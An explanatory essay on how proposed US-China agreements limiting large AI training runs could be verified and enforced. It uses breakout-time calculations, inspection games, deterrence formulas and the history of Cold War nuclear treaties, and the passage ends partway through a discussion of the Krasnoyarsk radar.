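# Enforcement after the fact and prevention beforehand in arms-control-style AI agreements

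## How does preventing a violation differ from enforcing a rule afterwards?

In arms control, rival states agree to limit a weapon or some other dangerous technology, and each worries that the other will cheat. An agreement can address that worry in two ways. *Ex ante prevention* blocks a prohibited act before it happens or takes away the means to commit it. *Post-hoc enforcement* establishes that a violation has occurred and responds to it. For example, electronic locks on many nuclear weapons prevent anyone from using them without authorisation. A ban on underground nuclear tests has to rely on enforcement afterwards, because seismographs detect an explosion only once it has happened. Both approaches depend on *verification*, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps the rules. For prevention, this includes checking that the locks work.

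People who want international limits on advanced AI face the same choice between preventing violations and enforcing the rules afterwards. States have not concluded a binding agreement of this kind, so every claim about how one would work is a proposal, a calculation or an inference from older regimes.

### The reference agreement

According to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, developers build an AI model from three inputs: data, algorithms (the code that turns the data into a working model) and *compute*, the processing work done by specialised chips. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. During a *training run*, the chips process the data and adjust the *model weights*, the billions or even trillions of numbers that make up the model and determine its behaviour. Large runs take place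 in data centres, industrial buildings that supply thousands of chips with power, cooling and fast connections. The resulting weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has it can copy it and use the model elsewhere without repeating the training.

Suppose the United States and China ban any training run above 10^26 FLOP on covered chips, unless the party running it declares it in advance and lets the other side monitor it. This case is slightly adapted from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements. The article leaves the threshold open, so 10^26 is an illustrative figure. It is about 25 times the training compute that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

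This reference agreement lets either government train a model of any size, provided it does so openly. This openness gives each side warning of what the other is training, and a secret training run would remove that warning.

### One secret run

A government that decided to cheat with 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, would need about eight weeks to reach the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, and the threshold is ten thousand times higher, so this assumes the same efficiency at larger scale. The chips would cost about $625 million at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen. The government would also need a building for them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt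 site, which is many times larger than this scheme requires.

In the table below, the dates up to the end of the run follow from these figures. The later dates are assumptions, included only to show the intervals.

| Stage | Month | What begins or ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chips acquired and installed | 0–4 | Breakout time begins with the decision to cheat |
| Run started | 4 | The violation begins, and with it the detection lag |
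| Run finished | 6 | Breakout time ends; the weights exist and can spread |
| Evidence found | 9 | Detection lag ends; enforcement gap begins |
| Violation formally established | 11 | |
| Response decided | 12 | |
| Response takes effect | 15 | Enforcement gap ends |

*Breakout time* is the time a party needs to gain the prohibited capability once it decides to violate, which is six months in this example. The *detection lag* is the time from the start of the violation to the first usable evidence of it, here five months. The *enforcement gap* is the time from detection to a response that changes the violator's position. It is six months in the example, but such a response may never come, which is why the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in 1961 what would follow detection.

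Of the three numbers, the breakout time is the most sensitive to assumptions. Finke uses the four-month building time for a country that starts well behind and has just acquired its chips. The United States and China already own large data centres, and a government that diverts one of them skips the building stage. Its breakout time is then just the length of the run, which is eight weeks with 20,000 H100s or about eleven days with 100,000. The second figure is too short because very large clusters waste some of their capacity, though newer chips would reduce the time. The rival also learns little from knowing that the data centre exists. As Harack and colleagues point out, the same hardware can perform very different computations, and a satellite picture of the building does not reveal which one is under way.

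The stages between evidence and response take time for reasons that have little to do with sensors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from a US government assessment of verification for the START nuclear treaty, which treated collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks. A government with good evidence may also hesitate to show it. Harack and colleagues note that disclosure could expose the source if the evidence came from a spy or an intercepted message. So the party that detects a run in month nine may know about it for some time before it can persuade anyone else.

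### Blocking, interrupting and responding

Prevention blocks a prohibited training run instead of responding to it afterwards. One proposal is licensing, under which a chip needs remote permission before it unlocks its full capabilities. This is a *hardware-enabled mechanism*, a feature of a chip or its housing that reports or limits what the chip does. A cruder method is to limit how many chips can be in one place. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about 190 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a cheater with only one such cluster could not practically complete a run of that size. A cheater could, however, try to link many small clusters. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training spread over many sites will work with little loss, in which case limiting concentration is not enough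 without also counting the chips.

Interruption happens during the run, between months four and six. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, lists on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices on or near the chips as ways to catch a prohibited workload while it runs. Catching it counts as prevention only if someone can then stop the run in time. Suppose the evidence arrives in the third week of an eight-week run. If the inspector can cut the power, the run stops at well under half of its planned compute. If the two governments must first hold six weeks of consultations, the run finishes before they do, and the evidence can only support enforcement afterwards.

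Between great powers, it is hard to find someone who can interrupt a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect shutdown to remain reliable as a last resort, because an operator with all of a facility's chips in one place can cut their power from a single point. However, they set aside questions of law and sovereignty, and under the reference agreement the operator may take orders from the government that is cheating. The operator's power switch therefore does little against a rogue state, though it protects against a rogue company. Finke describes a more favourable arrangement from the literature, in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them, but his own analysis assumes they have no such power. Developers also routinely save copies of the weights during training, so a cheater who loses one data centre can resume from the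 last copy in another. An effective interruption has to reach the saved copies or deny the violator other chips.

Enforcement after a training run has ended can include audits of training records, formal findings, sanctions or a change in the other side's own AI programme. By then the weights may have been copied to many disks. Daley writes that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after training and copying "provides information, not a warning", and asks for monitoring during training, rapid challenges and graduated consequences. His wider argument, that better monitoring can also mean better spying, concerns how much of this the parties would accept. A late response can change the two states' positions relative to each other, but no sanction removes the knowledge of how to build the model, and few could guarantee the deletion of every copy.

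Enforcement after a violation can take two forms. A *restorative measure* returns the parties to where they would have stood without the agreement. For example, if China trained a model in secret, the United States could drop its own obligations. A *punitive measure* leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied, for instance through trade sanctions that cost it more than it gained from the secret model. Speed matters for both, and some agreements try to respond faster by including a *snapback*, a rule under which suspended sanctions return unless a new decision stops them. A snapback shortens the time between finding a violation and responding to it, but doesn't shorten the time needed to find it.

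Gan, an economist, has worked out how fast a restorative response must be in a related case, a mutual pause in AI development. The follower secretly resumes work while the leader keeps to the pause. Let *D* be the delay before detection, *ℓ* the time the leader needs to restart its own programme after the alarm, and *T* the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen position. If the pause still has long to run, the leader restarts ahead only when

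*D* + *ℓ* < *T*.

These quantities correspond to the detection lag, the enforcement gap and the breakout time, the last counted from the start of the secret work. In Gan's example, *T* is 12 months when the pause begins. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. *T* falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and to 5.7 after two years. If the parties had agreed at the outset that detection within a year was good enough, detecting a violation ten months after it began at month 12 would meet their standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month earlier.

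The 8.6-month figure is not a forecast, because it assumes a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and compute doubles every six months. The inequality itself also holds for other numbers. A restorative response has a modest aim: a leader that restarts in time keeps its lead, but the secret programme continues. Even when such a response satisfies the inequality, it is still post-hoc enforcement.

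One regime can use all three designs. Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, ban larger ones, track chips from the factory onwards, and enforce the rules with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting forbidden projects. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, both this proposal and one by Harack and colleagues include prior authorisation, limits built into hardware, checks on running chips and ways to audit declared runs afterwards. The survey records which measures each proposal mentions, but doesn't assess whether two rival governments would ever give each other the authority to use them.

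### The timing of checks

Most large runs under the reference agreement would be lawful ones, and for these the parties must settle when the checking takes place. Harack and colleagues call the inspected party the Prover and the inspecting party the Verifier, and separate four moments:

1. The Prover implements the rule.
2. The Prover gives the Verifier a commitment about what it did.
3. The Verifier becomes able to check the claim.
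4. Enforcement follows, if the check shows a need for it.

Suppose an American company declares a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and trains the model under the agreed conditions. Its machines record what they computed and produce a cryptographic commitment, which prevents the company from altering the records later and does not yet reveal them to the Chinese side. Weeks or months afterwards, Chinese inspectors test the records against the declaration, perhaps in a special facility that both sides trust. A dispute about consequences can begin only after that test.

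The Verifier wants these moments close together, because the Prover could be out of compliance unnoticed at any time between the first and the third. The Prover often wants them further apart, because training records can reveal how a company builds its models or what a military uses them for, and such secrets lose some of their value with age. A request for delay is therefore weak evidence of guilt, since honest and dishonest laboratories have the same reason to make it. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin with long delays and shorten them gradually as the parties grow used to the arrangement. They also warn that the sealed records could be false and nobody would find out until much later. Opening some records early, at random, would reduce this risk. The Prover may also come to prefer shorter delays, because cooperation is easier to sustain when each side can quickly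 see and respond to what the other does.

How much delay is tolerable depends on the breakout time. Harack and colleagues observe that in nuclear verification, how long a state would need to build a weapon affects how often inspectors must visit. By the same logic, if a data centre can finish a forbidden run in eight weeks and inspectors visit quarterly, the whole run could happen undetected between two visits unless tamper-evident records cover the time in between.

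Technical design can also change when enforcement happens. Licensing enforces the rule before a violation, because a chip without permission does not perform the computation. Harack and colleagues also discuss forcing the encryption of all data that leaves a facility. If the decryption key became available only after a successful check, a check made after training could still prevent the step that matters most, which is getting usable weights out of the building. This works only for chips inside the monitoring system. A run on hidden chips produces no commitment for anyone to open, so the rival has to discover it by other means.

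## Can a rule checked only afterwards bind without penalties?

Suppose the rival discovers the hidden run. It has satellite pictures, a defector's testimony and a fair estimate of the compute, and nobody seriously doubts the violation. Whether the violator gains from cheating now depends on how the rival responds. The response a government expects also affects its decision whether to cheat in the first place.

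Around 1960, American officials were putting most of their effort into finding violations. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) reported that the largest research investment in arms control was a Defense Department project on detecting nuclear tests, with a budget of $60 million in one year. Fred Iklé thought the debate neglected what would happen after a violation was detected.

### Iklé's argument

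In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research institute RAND, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it also fears consequences that outweigh what it gains from a violation. He examined four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, restorative military measures, and punitive measures that go further. A year later he published the argument in *Foreign Affairs* as "After Detection—What?", where he was pessimistic about nearly every response. Roberts (2001) quotes and summarises the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

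Iklé doubted that world opinion would quickly do the violator any political or military harm, partly because the public forgets. *Is International Inspection Necessary?* (The Spectator, 1962) added that other governments would judge a disputed violation mainly by their own interests, as they had in 1950, when a country's side in the Cold War determined whether it accepted that North Korea was the aggressor.

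The injured state may also hold back from responding. According to Roberts, Iklé expected it to care more about its long-term policies than about answering a violation it could no longer undo. For example, the US government might receive evidence of a secret Chinese training run three months after the run ended, when the two governments are close to signing a trade deal. The model would exist whether or not the US protested, and a protest could prevent the deal.

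Iklé thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he doubted that they would work without military measures behind them. He expected restorative measures to deter little. If the injured state only resumes its own nuclear tests, for example, the violator may reason that it wins if it isn't caught and is no worse off if it is, an attitude Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In a punitive response, the injured state would give up negotiated restraint altogether and rearm, so the violator might end up weaker than before it cheated. This deters better, but the injured state would need a larger defence budget and face a greater risk of an arms race, so the violator may doubt that it will respond this way.

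Finkelstein cited Iklé's article but ranked the purposes of a response differently, putting punishment last, behind deterring violations and repairing the imbalance they create. He also pointed out that a response need not copy the violation. If a rival built forbidden missiles, for instance, a state could step up its own research on missile defence.

Writers on AI agreements have not settled this either. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and list as a limitation that they do not specify what response would deter a violation.

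### How large must the penalty be?

A simple calculation shows what Iklé's argument requires. Let *G* be what a government gains from a successful violation, *p* the probability that the other side detects the violation, and *S* what the government loses from the penalty that follows. Assume for now that compliance is worth zero and that the government cares only about the average outcome.

In some cases, detection strips the violator of its gain. An inspector finds a prohibited training run in its third week, for example, and has the power cut. The violator then receives *G* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *S* with probability *p*, so cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS* on average. It does not pay if

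*pS* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*.

In other cases the gain survives detection, as it would if the run had finished and the violator had copied the weights to other disks. The violator receives *G* whether or not anyone catches it, and cheating is worth *G* − *pS*. Deterrence then requires

*pS* ≥ *G*.

With a gain of *G* = 100 and a detection probability of *p* = 0.9, a penalty of about 11 is enough to deter a violation if the violator loses the gain when caught, but the penalty must be about 111 if the violator keeps it. At any detection probability, taking away the gain reduces the penalty needed by exactly *G*.

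If there is no penalty and being caught only means losing the gain *G*, cheating has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G*, where *p* is the chance of detection. This is positive unless detection is certain. Even a 99% chance of detection leaves an expected gain of 0.01*G*. If violators keep the gain even when caught, certain detection would not deter them either.

Iklé's doubts about whether the injured state will respond affect *p*. A violator loses nothing if its rival detects the run but lets it pass, so *p* should be the probability that the rival responds to a violation. If the rival detects nine violations in ten but responds to only half of those, *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

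| Probability that a violation meets with a response | Penalty needed if the response strips the gain | Penalty needed if the gain survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 111 |
| 0.45 | 122 | 222 |
| 0.3 | 233 | 333 |

The average quality of monitoring is also a poor guide to *p*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheater looks for the part of a verification regime where detection is least likely. Suppose that inspectors would notice the diversion of declared chips 95% of the time but the use of smuggled chips only 30% of the time. The penalty then has to deter smuggling, so the last row of the table applies. This assumes that smuggling costs the cheater no more than diversion and that the cheater does not combine several small violations.

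### Inspection games

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but inspectors can choose when to visit, and the inspected party can adapt. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces them to the arms control problems of the 1960s. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), their purpose is to find the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the inspected party to obey the rules even though it would break them if it stood to gain.

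The mathematician Melvin Dresher devised one of the earliest of these games. An inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party may commit one violation. It can count the visits as they occur. A visit in the same period as the violation always catches it, and a violation in any other period succeeds. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version in which a caught violator pays *b* times the reward it was hoping for. For *n* periods, *m* visits and one violation, the inspected party can expect the following share of the reward:

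C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0)*b^m* + C(*n*, 1)*b^(m−1)* + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. Without a penalty, *b* is zero and the expression reduces to (*n* − *m*)/*n*. An inspector with three visits a year can then do no better than to make each month equally likely to get one, and the cheater still expects 75% of the reward. A penalty equal to the reward, which was Dresher's own assumption, brings this down to 55%. A penalty of ten times the reward brings it down to about 5%.

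A heavy penalty also changes how the inspector uses the visits. When the penalty is ten times the reward for cheating, the chance of a visit in the first month falls from 25% to less than 9%, because a small risk of being caught is enough to discourage cheating and the inspector can save visits for later. But in this version of the game, no finite penalty reduces the inspected party's expected gain from cheating to zero. Both sides act at random and at the same time, so the inspected party still cheats occasionally.

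The inspector can do better by committing to a plan in advance. Von Stengel credits Michael Maschler with introducing this idea, known as inspector leadership, in 1966. The inspector announces how likely a visit is in each period, without revealing the dates, and sticks to those probabilities. The inspected party then obeys the rules as long as the inspector has visits left. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply the principle to inspections over time that can produce false alarms, and find that it leads to lawful behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

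Inspector leadership has two limits that matter for a treaty. First, if the agreement fixes the number of visits per year, the inspected party can violate it safely after the last visit, unless the inspector saves one for the end of the year. Second, the announcement works only if a caught violator ends up worse off than one that complied. If *b* is zero, the inspected party has nothing to lose by trying to cheat, so better scheduling cannot replace the penalty.

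A violation that takes longer can be deterred with a smaller penalty, though. Von Stengel's version allows for violations in stages, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes the quantity needed for a bomb. Suppose a violation takes several months, pays off only at the end, and stops if a visit catches it. With three visits a year and no penalty, his formula gives the cheater 75% of the reward if the violation takes one month, 55% if it takes two, and less than 2% if it takes eight. Under the reference agreement, 20,000 H100s need about two months to reach the threshold, and 5,000 would need almost eight. A government with only 5,000 chips in an inspected building could therefore expect little from cheating, and the cost of the scheme might deter it without any penalty. This does not work for a building that the inspectors do not know about.

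### The loss of the agreement as a penalty

The calculations above treat compliance as worth zero, although governments sign agreements because they expect to benefit from them. If the United States and China both prefer mutual restraint to a race, a violator that brings the race back loses something it valued, so the two sides are not really "even" after a restorative response. *The Spectator*'s article gives the moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 as an example. No court or treaty organisation enforced it. The article says the sanction was that the American, British and Soviet governments were each prepared to resume testing if they caught another cheating.

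Game theorists analyse this kind of sanction as a game that the two sides repeat every month. Let *T* be a government's monthly payoff while it cheats undetected (not the catch-up time in Gan's inequality), *R* its payoff while both comply, and *P* its payoff once the agreement has collapsed, with *T* > *R* > *P*. A payoff that arrives a month later is multiplied by a discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, to give its present value. The rival discovers the cheating after *L* months and permanently stops complying.

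A government that complies forever receives a total of *R*/(1 − *δ*). One that cheats receives *T* for *L* months and *P* from then on, for a total of

[(1 − *δ^L*)*T* + *δ^L P*]/(1 − *δ*).

Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

*δ^L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *δ* = 0.95, the agreement can tolerate a detection lag of 13 months if secret cheating yields 5 a month, but only 2 months if it yields 20. The tolerable lag depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.95 a month, a government values a benefit a year away at 54% of an immediate one. With a more patient 0.99, the tolerable lags rise to 68 and 11 months.

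The formula assumes that the rival responds as soon as it detects the violation. If the rival delays, the cheater keeps collecting *T*, so *L* has to include the enforcement gap. In the example of the secret training run, the detection lag was five months and the enforcement gap another six. Counting all eleven months instead of only the first five lowers the largest monthly temptation the agreement can withstand from about 9.8 to about 5.6.

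Detection also need not be certain. Suppose the rival has the same chance, *q*, of discovering the cheating in each month that it continues. With the original numbers, compliance is the better choice if *q* is at least about 5% when the temptation is 5, and about 45% when it is 20. In the one-off calculation without a penalty, cheating was the better choice whenever it had any chance of going undetected. Here the violator risks losing a continuing benefit, so a modest monthly chance of discovery can be enough to deter cheating without formal sanctions.

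### What reciprocity assumes

This result depends on several assumptions, starting with the rival's willingness to let the agreement collapse. Both sides do better when both comply (*R*) than when neither does (*P*), so after a violation both have a reason to forgive and start again. Iklé's injured state, which has more important policies to pursue, is in this position. A violator that expects the agreement to resume has less to lose. With a temptation of 5, a suspension has to last at least seven months to deter cheating if the total lag is five months, and at least 28 months if the lag is eleven.

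A fixed end date causes a similar problem. With a lag of five months, a government with less than a year of the agreement left would lose too little future cooperation to be deterred from cheating. Its rival can work this out too, which gives both of them a reason to cheat even earlier. One proposal that Gan discusses, a pause in frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040, has such an end date. The calculation leaves out anything the parties hope to gain from each other after the agreement ends, as well as reasons for keeping agreements that have nothing to do with penalties, such as domestic law or a habit of compliance.

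Negotiators can try to keep the temptation small. According to Finkelstein, the American disarmament plan of 1962 would have cut major weapons by 30% over three years, in annual steps of 10%. If one side failed to make its cuts, the other would have been at a disadvantage of less than 10% in any one year. Negotiators can also make the agreement more valuable, which increases the gap between *R* and *P*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in controls, argues that the more an AI agreement reduces the probability of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, the more a state gives up by abandoning it.

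In Gan's model of a mutual pause, the pause can last only if both countries gain at least as much from it as effective monitoring costs. As compute grows, the follower could catch up faster, so deterrence takes more monitoring. In his example, the cost becomes too high 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the pause could not start. Deterrence also takes more monitoring when the rivals are closer. A follower that has the leader's compute but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

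Gan assumes the payoffs in his model, and different payoffs would change the exact months. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout the pause, so two governments that expect each other to race will do so, even when both could have sustained the pause.

### Gains that outlast detection

The most important assumption is that the injured party can still retaliate after *L* months, and that its retaliation brings the violator down to *P*. A decisive lead would break this assumption, and so would a smaller gain that the violator keeps even after retaliation.

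Suppose the secret run has produced a useful model, and the violator receives 2.5 a month after the agreement collapses instead of 1. With a temptation of 5, the tolerable detection lag falls from 13 months to 4. If the model raises the payoff after the collapse to 3 or more, no lag is short enough, because the violator does at least as well without the agreement as with it. Faster monitoring would then help only if it caught the run before the model was finished.

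Strategists knew of this difficulty long before AI. Finkelstein noted that there may be no way to reduce the violator's gain from some violations. If one side had secretly deployed enough nuclear forces to overturn the balance of deterrence, the victims would benefit little from knowing this for certain, because any response would expose them to those forces.

The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees applies the same reasoning to AI. An agreement that relies on verification alone leaves states able to defect suddenly. The paper concludes that such an agreement would become unstable and dangerous if important states believed that sudden defection could win the race. Each side would then have to worry about the other's fears as well as its intentions, since a state that expects its rival to defect has a motive to defect first.

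An AI model might give its owner a decisive lead, but this is uncertain and probably depends on the model. If a secretly trained model gave an advantage for only a few months, until a rival built its own, the rival's threat to resume training openly might be enough to deter the secret training. If the model could speed up the development of its successors, the violator's lead might grow after detection. Punishment would then have to hurt the violator more than the growing lead helped it, while the state imposing the punishment became relatively weaker.

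### Shavell on regulation and liability

Domestic lawmakers face a similar choice. A government that wants factories to be safe can make them follow safety rules or let accident victims sue for damages. Regulation applies before any harm occurs, while liability applies afterwards and prevents accidents only because firms expect to pay for them. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, and identified four factors that determine which works better.

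Two factors favour regulation. A firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and it may escape a lawsuit. Suppose a factory has a 1% chance of an accident that would cost its neighbours $1 billion. A $2 million safety system that removes the risk is worth buying, because the expected harm is $10 million. But a firm with only $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 million and the system looks too expensive. A rich firm would reach the same conclusion if it had only a 10% chance of being sued. Shavell explained that firms can escape suit when the harm is spread over many victims, when it appears only years later, or when nobody can prove who caused it.

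The other two considerations often favour liability. Firms tend to know more than regulators about the risks of their own work and the cost of reducing them. Liability can also be cheaper to administer, because courts act only when someone has been harmed, whereas inspectors must visit careful and careless firms alike. Shavell recommended combining liability with regulation, in proportions that depend on the four considerations.

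Limited ability to pay is also a problem with states, in a modified form. A fine won't bankrupt a great power, but its rivals can take only so much from it and are willing to take even less. Suppose a secret training run is worth 100 to a government and the worst penalty its rival would impose is worth 80. If the government keeps the gain after being caught, even certain detection cannot deter the run. If detection removes the gain, the rival has to detect and punish the violation at least 56% of the time to deter it. An AI catastrophe could also do far more harm than any state could pay for, and leave nobody able to collect compensation.

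Escape is probably a greater problem between states than in domestic law. A hidden run may leave little evidence, and no court can force a great power to answer for it. *The Spectator*'s article distinguished between a world authority stronger than any state, which did not exist, and the pressure states can put on each other. It called the second "precarious and uncertain", but it was the only one available. An injured state may also decide not to respond, for any of the reasons Iklé gave.

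Shavell's arguments for liability apply less clearly. A government training a model in secret knows more about the project than its rival does, but this knowledge makes it careful only if it expects to bear the losses from an accident. A compute threshold is crude, since it would prohibit some harmless runs along with dangerous ones. Administrative costs matter too, and checking compliance between rivals can also expose secrets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a state's security, but his own model counts only the resources spent on monitoring.

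States can also respond to a violation by withdrawing their cooperation for years. Shavell's accident victims usually lack this remedy. A factory's neighbours, for example, may have no agreement with it to withdraw from. Enforcement after the fact is therefore more promising for states than the comparison with liability suggests, as long as the violator still needs the other side's cooperation.

A treaty that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP resembles a safety regulation because it applies before a model has harmed anyone, and it allows the other party to respond to a banned run without waiting for an accident. But no agency can close a government's data centre the way a safety agency can close a dangerous factory, with help from the police if the owner refuses. If a government orders its engineers to ignore the ban, its rival has to detect the run and decide how to respond, which is still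 enforcement after the fact.

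## What followed violations of treaties between Washington and Moscow?

Treaties limited the nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, for more than fifty years, until February 2026. No court could rule on a violation, and neither government could force the other to comply without risking a nuclear war. A government that found a violation could complain, refuse to sign further agreements, build weapons of its own or leave the treaty.

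### How the treaties worked without a court

Each government collected most of the evidence itself through *national technical means*, meaning satellites and other sensors outside the other country's territory. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, describes how the two sides made this easier by agreeing not to attack each other's satellites or deliberately conceal their weapons. They also opened the roofs of missile silos when a satellite passed over, so that the other side could confirm the missiles were still inside.

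Either government could raise a complaint in the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met to clear up ambiguities. Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, had access to its classified minutes. She found little cooperation and much finger-pointing during Ronald Reagan's presidency, though she thinks the continuing dialogue was valuable in itself.

If talks failed, the treaties allowed a party to withdraw, and both countries had the industry to rearm. Chayes believes the weapons deterred each side far more than verification did. Both countries had so many weapons that a slight imbalance could not threaten their security, so neither could gain much from a small violation.

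No neutral body judged the evidence, so an accusation could also be wrong. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reports that American agencies split three to three in 1987 on whether Soviet underground tests had probably exceeded the size a treaty allowed. Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site showed that the Americans had been overestimating the size of the explosions. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, believes politics influenced Reagan's finding. An automatic penalty would have punished the Soviet Union for a violation it had probably not committed.

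### Nitze's standard of effective verification

In December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks began, then had to persuade the Senate that the Soviet Union could not benefit from cheating. Senator Jesse Helms thought it could, and cited military intelligence data suggesting that the Soviets had up to 300 more of these missiles than the 650 they had declared, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988).

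Nitze admitted that some missiles might stay hidden. He called verification effective if the United States could detect any "militarily significant" violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. In a speech reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), he added that this ability to detect and respond would itself deter violations.

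Nitze's standard ties detection to response, as Gan's inequality does for a pause in AI development, but its deadline is the point at which the violation becomes militarily significant. If a violation takes five years to matter and the other side takes two years to discover it, the same monitoring is adequate when the response takes two more years but inadequate when it takes four.

Nitze thought the INF Treaty met the standard because a hidden missile would lose value over time. The Soviets could not test such missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing. Without flight tests, Soviet commanders would trust the missiles less each year. He expected the planned Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) to need more intrusive inspections, because it would limit the number of long-range missiles instead of banning them. A single missile in the wrong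 place is evidence that a ban has been violated, but checking compliance with a limit requires an accurate count.

In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate and added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk.

Neither version resolves Iklé's question, because a government that can respond in time may still decide not to. Senator Malcolm Wallop argued that politicians who had staked their reputations on an agreement would not want the public to think it had failed, and that a leader who announced a violation would also have to propose a new policy to make up for it. Reagan's national security adviser recommended Wallop's article to the president in October 1983, and it is preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). The conservative Heritage Foundation's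 *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* objected that the treaty contained no penalties.

### Destroyed missiles and a guarded factory

The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy the missiles it covered, so it did not rely only on the threat of a response. By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles, which could carry 3,154 warheads, and 825 launchers, according to Senate figures that Hafemeister cites. The treaty also banned production and flight tests. To get its missiles back, a Soviet government would have had to build new ones, test them and train crews again, and each step would have given the United States another chance to notice. Elimination therefore lengthened the breakout time, although the Soviet Union still knew how to build the missiles.

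American inspectors also kept a permanent watch on the missile factory at Votkinsk. The factory had assembled the SS-20, the mobile missile that most worried NATO, and Nitze said the Soviets could most readily resume assembling it there. Votkinsk still made long-range missiles that the treaty permitted, so the inspectors used an X-ray system called Cargoscan to check what left the plant.

This was close to prevention. Inspectors would have detected an SS-20 leaving through the gate almost immediately, before it reached a military unit. But they could not seize a missile, and they saw nothing of what happened at factories they did not know about. They also depended on Soviet cooperation. For ten days in March 1990 the Soviets refused to let them X-ray missiles at the exit, and the dispute ended only when the Americans changed their procedures.

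The two sides settled most other disputes under the treaty in a similar way. The Soviets moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, although the rules required the two to travel separately, and changed the practice after talks in the treaty's Special Verification Commission. When they parked some SS-20s just outside two elimination sites, the parties redrew the sites' boundaries. Hafemeister attributes these violations mostly to sloppiness and disagreement about procedures, and considers none militarily significant. The Soviet Union had little to gain by continuing them, which probably made them easy to correct.

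A more serious case came to light in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles. The United States had not known that East Germany had any. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 of these missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and said it had done so before the treaty came into force. Washington concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on elimination. It pressed for the missiles to be destroyed, but the administration told the Senate that delaying START until this happened was not in American interests. Iklé had predicted that an injured state would behave this way, putting its larger policy ahead of the violation.

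The case against the Soviet Union was also weaker than it looked. The American negotiators had not asked about missiles held by allies, partly to avoid discussing missiles that the United States controlled jointly with West Germany.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States was less forgiving about a radar in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles and allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie reminded the secretary of state in 1988 that the negotiators had restricted such radars because they took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. The rule therefore lengthened the breakout time, meaning the time a country would need to build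 a prohibited defence, and made a violation visible early.

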